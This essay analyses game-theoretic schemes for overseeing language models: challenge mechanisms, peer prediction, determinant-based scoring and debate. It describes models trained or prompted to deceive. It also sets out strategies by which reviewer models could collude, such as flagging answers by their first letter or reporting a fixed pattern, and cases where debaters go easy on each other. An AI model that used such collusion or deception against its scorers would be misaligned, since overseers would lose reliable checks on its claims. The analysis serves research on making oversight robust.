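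A third stage removes this protection. Eccles and Wegner construct a three-stage game in which a worker can ask for the high wage, the firm can grant it or call for a test, and the worker's choice in the test reveals their type. The game is meant to give low-ability workers the high wage and able workers the low wage. In a bad equilibrium, nobody asks for the high wage because the firm would assume that any request came from an able worker and call for the test. The firm has a nearly perfect signal of each worker's type, but an unexpected request outweighs it.

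The buyer-seller example has the same weakness if the fine is 10 instead of 9. Suppose the buyer knows the quality exactly and the seller believes any report of "low" is a lie. A buyer with a low-quality item then gets −4 by saying "high" and overpaying, but −5 by saying "low", being challenged and refusing the offer. With a fine of 9, the two payoffs are equal. A designer might choose a larger fine to deter lies more strongly, but it also makes honest reports riskier for the people who make them.

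Later designs try to avoid long chains of inference. In *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) present a two-stage Simultaneous Report mechanism that can enforce any rule under common knowledge of the facts, and prove that it withstands small amounts of noise. The guarantee relies on *initial rationalizability* instead of equilibrium. This assumes that players start out believing in each other's rationality but allows them to revise their beliefs in any way after a surprise. The robustness result is consistent with the theorem about monotonic rules because it covers cases where each player's values are private, so that no player learns about its own payoffs from the other's moves. In experiments, the mechanism did better on honesty and efficiency than several earlier ones.

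A slight preference for telling the truth would also help. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, show that if players have such a preference and the designer can punish them separately, two rounds of deleting strictly dominated strategies are enough to enforce any rule. Their main result assumes that the players know the facts.

These replies help less in oversight than in trade. A buyer knows what an item is worth to them, but a model may not know whether its proof is valid, and another model's objection may be good evidence that it isn't. Both models are trying to learn whether a claim is true, so Eccles and Wegner's assumption fits only a model that already knows whether its claim is true.

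### Challenges in the laboratory

The theory concerns perfectly rational players. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested a similar mechanism on 348 students in Melbourne, half of them buyers and half sellers. An item was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, and the price was half the announced value. The fine was 25. A challenged buyer who had announced 20 could buy the item for 25, and one who had announced 70 could buy it for 75. If the buyer refused, both parties lost 25.

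Each student played ten rounds with exact information and ten with noise. The signal was the colour of a ball drawn from a container. In the noisy rounds, one or two of the 20 balls were the wrong colour, so each party's signal was wrong 5% or 10% of the time.

Even with exact information, buyers of a high-value item announced the low value 30.8% of the time. The later stages worked almost as intended. Sellers challenged 93.4% of these lies and only 4.1% of honest high announcements, and buyers caught lying nearly always accepted the offer. The problem was what buyers expected. In a follow-up with 90 students, the experimenters paid buyers for accurate estimates of the risk of a challenge:

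| Buyer's announcement for a high-value item | Average estimate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| High (honest) | 30.4% | 9.1% |
| Low (a lie) | 58.7% | 85.0% |

At the actual rates, honesty was worth about 29.5 to a buyer and lying 26. At the rates buyers estimated on average, honesty was worth about 17 and lying 37. Most buyers who told the truth also expected to earn more by lying, so something other than money kept them honest. About a quarter of buyers lied in all of the last ten rounds. These buyers never saw what followed an honest announcement, so they had no chance to correct their estimates.

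Lies rose to 45.9% with 5% noise and 52.2% with 10%. With noise, sellers who received a low signal challenged about 20% of low announcements, compared with 4.8% under exact information. In a further test, 1% noise produced about as many lies as 5%.

These results are consistent with the theory's warning but don't confirm its mechanism. In the mixed equilibrium that Aghion and colleagues consider most relevant, purely self-interested buyers never lie about a high-value item, even with noise. Sellers in the noisy rounds still challenged more than 85% of lies, so lying remained unprofitable. Buyers again misjudged the sellers, and noise increased the error in both directions.

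Forbidding challenges to high announcements removes the buyer's main fear. Under this rule, lies in the second half of a session fell to 7.1% with exact information and 27.0% with 10% noise. The remedy works only when a designer knows in advance which announcements can't be profitable lies.

Retaliation is a separate problem, which the design above largely avoided by making revenge expensive. *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014) reports that buyers punished sellers for legitimate challenges, sellers became reluctant to challenge, and most participants opted out of the mechanism when given the choice. Estimates from the study's data suggest that a buyer would give up between $0.17 and $0.46 to destroy $1 of the seller's money. The later version of the study, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and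 Wilkening, 2021), traces the retaliation to the large fines and describes a redesigned mechanism with high rates of honesty.

It is unclear whether language models hold grudges of this kind, but training could plausibly give them similar mistaken expectations. A model that always concedes never learns how an honest defence would have fared. Forcing it to try both conceding and defending during training would correct this, provided that the models it faces later challenge it in the same way.

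### From buyers to models

A challenge mechanism needs two options that the reporter ranks differently depending on the facts. The buyer's ranking depends on the facts because the buyer cares about the item's quality. A model that cares only about its reward prefers more reward to less whether or not its claim is true, so a designer can't reproduce the test by offering a challenged model two fixed rewards. At least one of the rewards has to depend on the truth.

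One way to cross-examine a claim is to offer its author a bet. After a challenge, the author could withdraw the claim for a reward of 0.3, or stand by it and receive 1 if an expert later finds it true and nothing otherwise. The author would then stand by a claim it knows is true and withdraw one it knows is false. If everything is common knowledge, the threat of an expert check is enough, and the expert never has to carry it out.

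The author's doubts about what a challenge means carry over to this design. Suppose the author starts 90% sure of its claim but thinks the reviewer is better informed. If it believes a challenge is 25 times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, a challenge cuts its confidence to about 26%, and it withdraws. A reviewer with this reputation can win by challenging true claims. Once the author expects this, it should treat any challenge as weaker evidence, but how much weaker depends on what it believes about the reviewer and about what the reviewer expects it to do.

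A judge who can check the disputed step directly removes much of this fragility, because the result of a challenge then depends on the step and not on how the author interprets the challenge. Suppose 40% of answers are flawed and the author knows which. The author gets 1 for passing off a flawed answer as sound, −2 if caught, and 0 for admitting the flaw. The reviewer's reading is wrong 1% of the time, and the reviewer gets 1 for a correct challenge and −2 for a mistaken one.

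If the author always lied about flaws, a reviewer that read an answer as flawed would be 98.5% sure it was flawed and would challenge it. The equilibrium in which the author always lies and nobody objects therefore no longer exists. Complete honesty still isn't an equilibrium, because a reviewer that fully trusted the author would attribute any contrary reading to its own error. In equilibrium, the author lies about 3% of flaws, and the reviewer challenges about a third of the answers it reads as flawed. If the reviewer's error rate falls to 0.1%, the lying rate falls to about 0.3%. The outcome still depends somewhat on beliefs, but slight noise now does little damage.

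The judge doesn't have to be perfect, but with these payoffs a reviewer needs at least a two-thirds chance that the judge will uphold its challenge. If the judge gets only 65% of disputed steps right, even a reviewer that is certain of a flaw keeps quiet. Steering disputes towards steps that the judge finds easy helps, and debate protocols try to do this. Cohen and colleagues' cross-examination method has a similar advantage, because a judge may recognise that two statements contradict each other without knowing which is true.

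### Two biased experts and no check

If the judge can neither check a step nor settle a bet, it must rely on what the models say. Economists call this *cheap talk*, meaning messages that nobody can verify and that don't directly affect the sender's payoff. Comparing two experts' reports can still work if both experts know the facts exactly. Suppose two models know the severity of a flaw, and each wants the judge's estimate to be 0.1 too high. If the judge adopts the lower of the two reports, honesty is an equilibrium. When one model is honest, the other can't change the estimate by raising its own report, and lowering it moves the estimate further from the one it wants.

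If each model's reading has an independent error, however small, honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium under this rule. A model's report affects the estimate only when it is the lower of the two, and in those cases a higher estimate would be better for the model. The model therefore raises its report slightly, which makes no difference when the other report is lower.

When the models are biased in opposite directions, the judge has to deter lies through its response to disagreement. If both models know the facts exactly and report them honestly, they never disagree, so a theorist can assume the judge would respond to a disagreement with whatever belief deters both from lying. With noisy readings, honest models disagree constantly. The judge must then treat small gaps between their reports as honest errors, and each model can pass off a small lie as one.

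Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, used small errors of this kind to test truthful equilibria, and found that they fail the test when the question has a single dimension and the experts are strongly biased. With several dimensions, the judge can get the truth by relying on each expert only for the combination of dimensions on which that expert's interests match the judge's own. Any two reports are then compatible, so the judge never has to interpret a disagreement. But the judge has to know how each expert is biased, and a designer who can't read a model's preferences may not know this.

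## Scoring models by each other's answers

A designer who can neither check a step nor settle a bet can still use *peer prediction*, which rewards a model according to how much its answer helps to predict another model's answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the idea in 2005. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) explains that their scheme requires the designer to know in advance how the participants' information is correlated. In some later schemes, the designer instead asks the participants about the correlation or gives them many similar tasks. Qiu and colleagues get the probabilities used in scoring from an expert model.

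### Paying for prediction instead of agreement

Rewarding two models whenever they agree favors popular verdicts over honest ones. Suppose models A and B review answers, 10% of which are flawed, and each independently reads an answer correctly 80% of the time. When A reads an answer as flawed, the probability that B also does is only 0.385, because most answers are sound. A is therefore more likely to agree with B if it reports "sound".

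Qiu and colleagues use a rule that allows for how common each answer is. One participant is the source, another is the target, and the source's score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

where the expert supplies both probabilities. Participants take turns in both roles. The expert earns the sum of the two log-probabilities, which rewards accurate forecasts.

In the example, an expert that knows these numbers expects B to say "flawed" with probability 0.26 before it sees A's answer. This rises to 0.385 if A says "flawed" and falls to 0.216 if A says "sound". With natural logarithms, A's scores are:

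| | B says "flawed" | B says "sound" | A's expected score after reading "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says "flawed"** | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.037 |
| **A says "sound"** | −0.18 | 0.06 | −0.036 |

Honesty now pays, even though A expects B to disagree.

The rule also tends to favour the better informed. In a talk, Qiu and colleagues illustrated this with a question from a 1982 American college admissions test: how many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is 4, but the obvious answer, 3, misled even the person who set the question. Someone who knows the correct answer can guess that others will say 3, while someone who believes the answer is 3 has no reason to expect a 4.

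### A shared prior or a large crowd

The first theorem of Qiu and colleagues assumes that all participants and experts have the same prior. If everyone is honest, a participant's average score against another participant is the *mutual information* between their answers, which measures how much knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about the other. If only one participant distorts its answers, the expert still treats them as honest and predicts worse, which lowers that participant's score. If everyone distorts their answers and the expert learns to account for it, the answers still carry no more information than honest ones would. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives the participants a higher average score.

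Even with a shared prior, participants have to trust each other to report honestly. In the example, if A reads the answer as flawed, it should say "flawed" only if it thinks B will say "flawed" with probability at least 0.296. An honest B would do so with probability 0.385. But if A thinks there is more than a 23% chance that B calls every answer sound without looking, while the expert still takes B to be honest, A does better to say "sound".

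The second theorem of Qiu and colleagues replaces the shared prior with a crowd. Each participant and each expert now draws its own prior independently from one population of priors. Honest answering is then an ε-equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than ε by deviating, with probability at least 1 − η, if the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

16(I + D)/ε × log[(I + D)/ε + N/η].

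Here N is the number of possible answers, I is the maximum amount one participant's answer can shift the log-probability of another's, and D is the maximum amount two priors can differ on the log-probability of an answer. Averaging over many experts removes the gain from tailoring a lie to one expert's unusual prior.

The theorem can require many participants and experts. In the example, I is 0.39, and an honest reviewer earns on average about 0.019 more than one that always says "sound". If D is 0.11 (two priors differ by at most about 12% on any answer), ε is 0.01 and η is 0.05, the theorem requires 3,600 participants and 3,600 experts. With the same bounds, it requires about 4 million of each if an answer can be any text of up to 1,023 characters. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and the training experiment below used four participants and one expert.

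The second theorem also holds when participants disagree about the population of priors, because whether honesty is best for a participant depends on its beliefs about the others' priors, not on their actual priors. Qiu and colleagues stop at this second level of belief to keep the theorem simple. Participants can therefore be uncertain about how the other models see the world, but each must still expect the others to answer honestly.

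### What the experiments measured

In the training experiment, four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 domains. The only expert was the tiny SmolLM. Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned the Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then undid most of the damage by training it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score. Training on a judge model's verdicts worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

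Further experiments tested whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. The participants were copies of one model, some with an honest prompt and some with a deceptive one. Judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceptive participants were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally improved as the size gap widened. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, but a weak one must rely on the informant, so it is helped more by an honest informant and harmed more by a dishonest one.

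The results varied considerably between pairings. With an expert of 0.36 billion parameters and participants of 3 billion, the honest participant outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions. With an expert of 3 billion and participants of 7 billion, it did so on only 44%. Scores correlated strongly with accuracy across areas of mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively for general knowledge (−0.56).

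These evaluation results show how well the scores track honesty, but they don't test the equilibrium, because the participants followed prompts and did not choose answers to maximise their scores. Qiu and colleagues note that, from the theory alone, one would expect the method to work only for models trained on its rewards.

A test that varied the mix of honest and deceptive participants bears more directly on trust. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, a lone deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, a participant generally scored higher by being honest than by deceiving in every mix, although honest participants did not consistently outscore the deceivers when three of the four were deceptive. In the talk, Qiu and colleagues said they were not satisfied with their remedies for collusion,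 or with their remedy for participants' lack of incentive to reveal information that no other participant has.

### Rewards that depend on what each type believes

Bergemann and colleagues use peer scoring to control what agents do as well as what they report. Each agent reports its type, and the designer then recommends actions. The designer doesn't know an agent's type, but does know what every possible type believes about the other agents.

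An agent's reward has three parts. The first scores the beliefs of the type it reported against what the other agents report. If the reported type gives probability b to the reports that the others in fact make, the score is

Λ × (2b − the sum of the squares of all its probabilities),

where Λ sets the scale of the rewards. The second part subtracts the payoff that the reported type would get from the recommended action, so that an honest agent no longer cares which action it takes. The third is an infinite penalty for doing anything the designer didn't recommend.

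If the others are honest, an agent that reports the wrong type loses, on average, Λ times the squared distance between its real beliefs and those of the type it claims to be. Let δ be the smallest squared distance between the beliefs of any two types of the same agent. Let M be the largest difference between two types' payoffs from a recommended action, which is the most an agent can gain from a false report. Honesty is an equilibrium whenever Λ is at least M/δ.

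The required scale grows without limit as the types' beliefs converge. Suppose one type is certain that its partner will report H, another assigns that report probability h, and M is 1. Then M/δ is 4.5 when h is 2/3, 50 when h is 0.9 and 5,000 when h is 0.99. If two types have identical beliefs, no scale is large enough. This can easily happen in oversight, because a reviewer that wants flaws found and one that wants them missed may have the same beliefs about what their partners will report.

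Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark that assumes rewards are free and unlimited. Unlike the first theorem of Qiu and colleagues, it doesn't require a shared prior, but the designer must know what each type believes, whereas Qiu and colleagues leave the probabilities to the expert.

### A threshold of five-sixths

Extending a two-agent example from Bergemann and colleagues shows how much trust the scheme needs. The state of the world is 1 or 0 with equal probability. In state 1, both agents are of type H. In state 0, one agent is of type H and the other is of type L, and each agent is equally likely to be the type L one. The human wants both agents to take action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0, but each agent always prefers action 1.

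A type H agent thinks its partner is H with probability 2/3, while a type L agent is certain of it. With Λ = 1, the agents' total payoffs depend only on what they report (A's first):

| | B reports H | B reports L |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports H** | 7/9, 7/9 | 1/9, 1 |
| **A reports L** | 1, 1/9 | −1, −1 |

Game theorists call a game with this ranking of payoffs Chicken. An agent's own type doesn't appear in the table, so it matters only as evidence of what the partner will report. If the partner is honest, a type H agent earns 5/9 on average by reporting H and 1/3 by reporting L, while a type L agent earns 1 by reporting L and 7/9 by reporting H. Each type does better by reporting truthfully, so honesty is an equilibrium.

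Let x be the probability that an agent gives to its partner reporting H. Reporting H earns 7x/9 + (1 − x)/9, or 1/9 + 2x/3. Reporting L earns x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1. The two payoffs are equal when x is 5/6. Truthful reporting is therefore best for type H only when x is at most 5/6, and for type L only when x is at least 5/6.

A type L agent knows that its partner is H, so it expects an honest partner to report H for certain. It lies if it thinks the probability that its partner will misreport is above 1/6. A type H agent that trusts other type H agents lies only if it thinks type L agents misreport more than half the time. Because p-dominance requires every type to prefer honesty, honesty is p-dominant only for p of at least 5/6, where p measures how confident each player must be in the other. The figure for "both flag" in the original two-reviewer game was 2/3.

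Larger rewards don't help with this kind of doubt. Raising Λ multiplies every number in the table by the same factor, so the threshold stays at 5/6, halfway between the two types' beliefs of 2/3 and 1. If type H's belief were 0.99 instead of 2/3, the threshold would be 0.995, and a type L agent would lie once it thought the chance of misreporting was above 0.5%.

The doubt can also spread. Suppose type L agents are more suspicious than the scheme can tolerate and type H agents aren't. Both agents then report H whatever their type. If A works this out, it should always report L, because against a report of H, L earns 1 and H earns only 7/9. If B works out that A will do so, B should keep reporting H, and neither then has any reason to change.

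### Equilibria without information

This outcome is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which the reports carry no information about what the agents know. A earns 1, more than the average of 2/3 that each agent earns in the honest equilibrium, while B earns 1/9. The designer sees one H and one L every time, so it always recommends action 0 and is right only half the time.

The example has another uninformative equilibrium, in which each agent ignores its type and reports H with probability 5/6. The average payoff is also 2/3, so neither agent gains by moving to the honest equilibrium.

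Equilibria of this kind exist whenever payoffs depend only on the agents' reports and the set of possible reports is finite. If the agents ignore their private information, they are playing an ordinary finite game, and every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, possibly one in which agents choose their reports at random. Playing that equilibrium regardless of private information is then an equilibrium of the whole scheme. A designer can't remove it by adjusting the scores, but may be able to make it score lower than honest reporting.

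Under the rule of Qiu and colleagues, if every participant always says "sound" and the expert has learned this, each participant scores 0, while honest participants score more than 0 on average. According to the theorem, honesty gives every agent the highest payoff, but the proof covers only the participants. An expert's score comes from the log-probabilities it gave to the target's answer, which are highest when the answers are completely predictable. In the reviewer example, an expert averages −1.13 if the reviewers are honest and 0 if they always say "sound". Qiu and colleagues did not train their experts on these rewards, but they list joint training of all the roles as future work. They also acknowledge that the scheme they adapted had a guarantee about total payoffs, which they gave up for more stable scores.

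The structure theorem implies that a higher payoff is a weak reason to expect honesty, even for participants. The training method weakens this reason further because it uses only the ranking of answers to the same question. If all participants become honest together and all their scores rise, nobody's rank has to improve.

### Kong's "dominantly truthful" mechanism

A stronger reply is to make honesty best whatever the others do. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, does this by scoring agents across several similar tasks. For yes-or-no verdicts four tasks are enough:

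1. Two reviewers judge all four answers, and the designer splits the answers into two batches.
2. In each batch, the designer multiplies the number of answers that both call flawed by the number that both call sound. From this the designer subtracts the product of the two kinds of disagreement (A "flawed" and B "sound", and the reverse).
3. Each reviewer earns the product of the two batches' results.

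The calculation in step 2 is the *determinant* of a two-by-two table of counts, and the method extends to larger tables. On average, a reviewer's payment is proportional to the square of the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. If A misreports a random 10% of its readings, the determinant is multiplied by 0.8 and A's average payment by 0.64. B's misreporting also multiplies A's average payment by a factor, but one that A can't influence. A therefore does best to report honestly, whatever B's error rate or habit of lying.

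Kong proves that honesty is a dominant strategy and that reviewers earn at least as much when all are honest as under any other combination of strategies. They earn strictly more than they would from uninformative reporting if each has a partner whose readings are correlated with its own in the required way. The reviewers don't need a shared prior, and the designer doesn't need to know how their readings are correlated. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* applies a determinant-based score to language models, where several models of different origins evaluate a generator's output.

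Honest reporting still ties with other strategies in some cases. If B's reports are pure noise, A earns 0 on average whatever it does. A reviewer that swaps "flawed" and "sound" every time earns as much as an honest one, because squaring removes the change of sign. A designer would need a few answers of known quality to tell these two reviewers apart.

The guarantee also assumes that the tasks are independent and look alike beforehand, that the reviewers can't communicate, and that each reviewer applies the same reporting rule to every task separately. Kong considers this last assumption reasonable if each reviewer receives the tasks in its own random order. The result doesn't account for the effort that reviewing takes. No scheme of this kind can make effort worthwhile for one reviewer if the others make none.

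A model that reads a whole batch in one prompt may well break the rule about separate tasks. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, compares it to a conference reviewer who avoids rejecting every paper in a batch. Suppose two agents, A and B, always see the same signal, which is H or L with equal probability, and B reports H, L, H, L on the four tasks without looking at its signals. A then scores 0 on average if it is honest, but 1 every time if it reports the same pattern. If both are honest, each scores 1/4 on average. Honesty is therefore no longer dominant, and both agents score four times as much by reporting the uninformative pattern as by being honest.

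Frongillo also proves that honesty remains a best response, even among strategies that look at the whole batch, as long as the other agents treat each task separately. Honesty is therefore still a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, but whether it is a model's best response again depends on what the model expects its partners to do. Frongillo adds that the mechanism is generally not truthful when agents have finely graded signals but must give coarse answers, as when a reviewer that sees a 60% chance of a flaw must choose between "flawed" and "sound".

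Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, proves that a mechanism with this guarantee also needs at least 2n tasks when each reviewer has n possible answers. A severity scale from 0 to 10 would need 22 tasks, and free-form explanations would need impossibly many. If one reviewer gives star ratings from one to five and the other only says yes or no, the first reviewer's expected payment has to be zero.

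Kong also offers a four-task scheme for any number of possible answers, but it deters only relabelling and answers that ignore the evidence. In an example with three possible answers, a reviewer can raise its expected payment from 1/12 to 1/9 by merging two of them.

Using a separate session for each task would prevent a fixed pattern such as H, L, H, L, but not a shared rule based on an irrelevant feature of the task. Kong's 2019 paper mentions work on participants who collude by answering with the first letter of the question. Suppose the two reviewers from the first example call an answer flawed whenever its first letter is on a list that covers half of all answers. They then agree every time, and each earns about 60 times as much as under honest reporting. If only B uses the rule, and the letter is unrelated to quality, an honest A earns 0 on average. Two copies of the same model might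 arrive at such a rule without communicating.

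## Win-or-lose debate and its protection against belief errors

A shared rule such as flagging answers by their first letter can benefit two reviewers, but not two debaters when only one can win. Because the debaters have nothing to coordinate on, doubts about beliefs do much less damage than in the email game.

### A guarantee that ignores the opponent

Suppose debater A writes a two-step argument for a false claim and hides the flaw in one of the steps. Debater B can tell that the claim is false, but not which step is flawed. B disputes one step, the judge checks it, and B wins if that step is flawed. B can win half the time, wherever A put the flaw, by tossing a coin to pick the step. B can't do better than that if A also tosses a coin to place the flaw.

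The coin toss is each debater's *security strategy*, the strategy that guarantees its security level. By the minimax theorem, in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the highest expected payoff one player can guarantee itself equals the lowest to which its opponent can hold it. Game theorists call this payoff the game's *value*.

B may believe that A hides 60% of its flaws in step 1. If B always disputes step 1, it wins 60% of the time if that belief is right, but only 40% if A hides 60% of its flaws in step 2 instead. If B follows its security strategy and chooses the step by coin flip, it wins 50% of the time in both cases. A wrong belief can therefore hurt B only if B abandons that strategy to act on the belief.

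In the email game, the reviewers' security strategy was to pass the flawed answer, so doubt weakened oversight. In a zero-sum debate, an opponent with strange beliefs can't reduce a debater's payoff below its security level, the amount the debater can guarantee itself, and the opponent's mistakes can only help the debater.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) builds such a guarantee into the rules of a debate about whether a long computation ends in "yes". The computation can be a set of written instructions, some of which call for human judgement. In one example, the instructions describe a review of studies on caffeine and learning, and someone has to decide whether each study has a clear methodological flaw. Debater A claims that the answer is "yes", and debater B disputes this.

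1. At each step, A states the probability of a given result, such as a 75% chance that a human would call a certain study flawed.
2. A and B jointly draw a random number, which fixes the result of the step according to A's probability.
3. B may object at any step, which ends the debate. The judge puts that one step to human raters, and A wins if their answers come close enough to A's probability. Otherwise B wins.
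4. If B never objects, A wins if the computation ends in "yes".

For the random draw in step 2, separate copies of the two debaters each supply a number between 0 and 1, and the draw is the fractional part of the sum. This gives a small security guarantee, because the draw is uniformly random if either number is, whatever the other number is.

If the claim is true, an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5 against every possible B. The same bound holds for an honest B against every possible A if it is false. The opponent may have unlimited computing power, while the honest side's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the computation.

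A true claim therefore wins at least 60% of the time in every Nash equilibrium, since A could otherwise do better by switching to honest play. A false claim likewise loses at least 60% of the time, because B has the same option. A judge who takes the majority verdict of about 130 runs can raise this 60% guarantee to 99%.

This makes honesty safe but not dominant. Suppose A defends a true claim and believes that B never objects. Honest play then wins only as often as the computation ends in "yes", which may be little more than two-thirds of the time. Inventing a "yes" at the last step would win every time, unless A is wrong about B. Repeating the debate reduces the incentive to lie, because once honest play wins 99% of the time, a lie can add at most one percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a simpler protocol for cases where human judgements are perfectly predictable. The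 honest side always wins under this protocol, so honesty is dominant for a debater that cares only about winning.

The guarantee holds only if the final answer is not too sensitive to small changes in human judgement. If every judgement's probability shifts slightly, the probability of a "yes" must shift by less than K times as much, for some constant K. The number of human judgements the judge needs depends on K but not on the length of the computation. That number can still be large. With K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million judgements. The honest debater must also predict human judgements very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may be asking too much. Finally, a human with enough time must be able to check the whole argument by reading it.

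After training, the debate continues without human raters. The developer trusts A's output unless B objects. The payoffs that supported honesty are gone, so the developer relies on both models to keep playing as they did in training.

### The email game with only a win at stake

Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2019), in *Value-Based Distance Between the Information Structures*, measure how much the players' information can matter in zero-sum games generally. An *information structure* specifies how likely each state of the world is and what each player learns in it. The distance between two structures u and v is the largest difference they can make to the value of any zero-sum game g with payoffs between −1 and 1:

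d(u, v) = sup |val(u, g) − val(v, g)|, taken over all such games g.

By this measure, the information in the email game converges to common knowledge as the loss rate falls to zero. The earlier numbers (40% of answers flawed and 1% of messages lost) give a bound on the distance. Suppose B ignores the later confirmations and assumes that an answer is sound whenever it has received nothing. B is wrong only if the answer is flawed and the first message was lost, which happens 0.4% of the time. A wrong guess lowers B's payoff by at most 2, the gap between winning and losing, so B loses at most 0.008 on average. A always knows the truth and can play as it would under common knowledge. The value therefore changes by at most 0.008, or 0.4 percentage points in the chance of winning.

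More generally, suppose each player is, with probability at least 1 − ε, at least 1 − ε sure of the state. Gensbittel and colleagues prove that the value is then within 20ε of its level under common knowledge, whatever the players believe about each other. They explain that common knowledge concerns what the players know jointly, and that players need partly aligned interests to benefit from joint information. If the games don't have to be zero-sum, the same kind of measure puts almost any two different structures at the maximum distance of 2.

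A debater's optimal strategy under one structure also has a counterpart under the other that gives up at most twice the distance between the two structures. So a debater that is nearly sure of the facts can treat its best guess as common knowledge and lose little.

These results concern averages over all cases and assume a shared prior. They don't make higher-order beliefs irrelevant to every zero-sum game. Gensbittel and colleagues construct an infinite series of structures in which the players receive more and more signals. Any two structures in the series differ in value by at least some fixed amount, even though later ones share ever more orders of belief. In the games that reveal this difference, players report their signals in turn, and the first inconsistent report is penalized. By the paper's rough estimate, each signal must have at least 100 million possible values, and at that size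 the proof guarantees a difference of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Beliefs of very high order can therefore matter in principle, but the theorem doesn't show that their effect is large enough to notice.

### Same value, different arguments

A game's value can be stable even when the players' behaviour isn't. *On Continuity of Robust Equilibria* (Haimanko and Kajii, 2012) gives an example with two players and four actions each. In debating terms, each player picks one of two topics and then heads or tails. If they pick the same topic, they play matching pennies for a stake of 1. Otherwise, both get 0. The value is 0, and the players can reach it on either topic or by mixing the two.

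Haimanko and Kajii then add a small chance that the payoffs are different. In one variant, a rare type of player 2 has a dominant reason to play heads on the first topic. Player 1 thinks it slightly more likely than not that it faces this type, so it also picks the first topic. The next type of player 2 responds to that, and so on through the chain, until nobody ever picks the second topic. A mirror-image variant leads everyone to the second topic. The chance of different payoffs can be arbitrarily small, so an observer who knows the game almost perfectly still can't predict which topic the players will argue about.

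Rare doubts about the payoffs of a win-or-lose debate hardly change each debater's chance of winning. *Correlated optimin* (2026) proves that every correlated equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game pays exactly the game's value. An inequality in Kajii and Morris's proof extends this to nearby games. If there is a 1% chance that the payoffs differ from those of a win-or-lose game, each debater's chance of winning, scored by the original rules, stays within one percentage point of the value in *every* equilibrium. By contrast, doubts this rare could eliminate flagging in the two-reviewer game.

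By Kajii and Morris's test, behaviour is also stable on average if the zero-sum game has only one Nash equilibrium, and so only one correlated equilibrium. Zero-sum games with randomly drawn payoffs almost always have a single equilibrium. The payoffs needn't be exactly zero-sum, because *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?* (2009) reports that a two-player game with a unique correlated equilibrium still has only one when its payoffs change slightly.

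But the payoffs of a win-or-lose debate are far from random, because any two arguments that are certain to win earn the same reward. Ties are therefore likely to be common, and ties gave the topic game its many equilibria. Haimanko and Kajii show that every zero-sum game has an equilibrium that passes a milder test, which lets players make mistakes that shrink to zero as the doubt does. In the topic game, however, "always the first topic" and "always the second" both pass this test.

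A debate's value may also be stable but wrong. If a judge favours long critiques, as the judge in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs did, the side that writes more has a secure advantage whatever the debaters believe. Zero-sum payoffs protect a debate from the debaters' doubts about each other, but they don't tie winning to the truth. Doubly-efficient debate relies on its rules and its assumptions about human judgement for that.

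### Attack or go easy

All of this assumes that the debaters want only to win. Suppose instead that each has found a flaw in the other's case and can attack it or go easy. If both attack, or neither does, the judge is equally likely to pick either side. A lone attacker wins. The debaters may also gain something outside the debate, worth s to each, if both go easy. A's payoff comes first:

| | B attacks | B goes easy |
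|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **A goes easy** | −1, 1 | s, s |

With s = 0 the game is zero-sum. Let x be the probability that A gives to B attacking. Attacking pays A an expected 1 − x, and going easy pays (1 − x)s − x, so attacking is better by

1 − (1 − x)s.

If s is below 1, this is positive for every x, and attacking is dominant. If s is above 1, A does better by going easy when it thinks B will go easy with probability greater than 1/s. Attacking is risk-dominant if it is better at x = 1/2, which requires s to be below 2.

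| s | Probability of B going easy at which A is indifferent | Attacking is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | dominant |
| 0.5 | none | dominant |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | risk-dominant, but not dominant |
| 3 | 0.33 | an equilibrium, but not risk-dominant |

Attacking guarantees a payoff of at least 0 at every s, so it is always the security strategy. But when s is above 1, a debater that expects its opponent not to attack has a reason not to attack either.

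When s is between 1 and 2, the debaters' doubts about each other's beliefs help the judge. Suppose s is 1.5 in 40% of debates and 0 in the rest, only A learns which, and the debaters' computers exchange messages as in the email game. Attacking is dominant when s is 0, and this makes attacking the best choice at every later stage of the exchange too. At each stage, a debater that has received no reply to its last message gives its opponent a 50.25% chance of attacking, and going easy would be worth that risk only if s were at least 2.01. So the debaters always attack, even after a hundred confirmations that both would gain by going easy.

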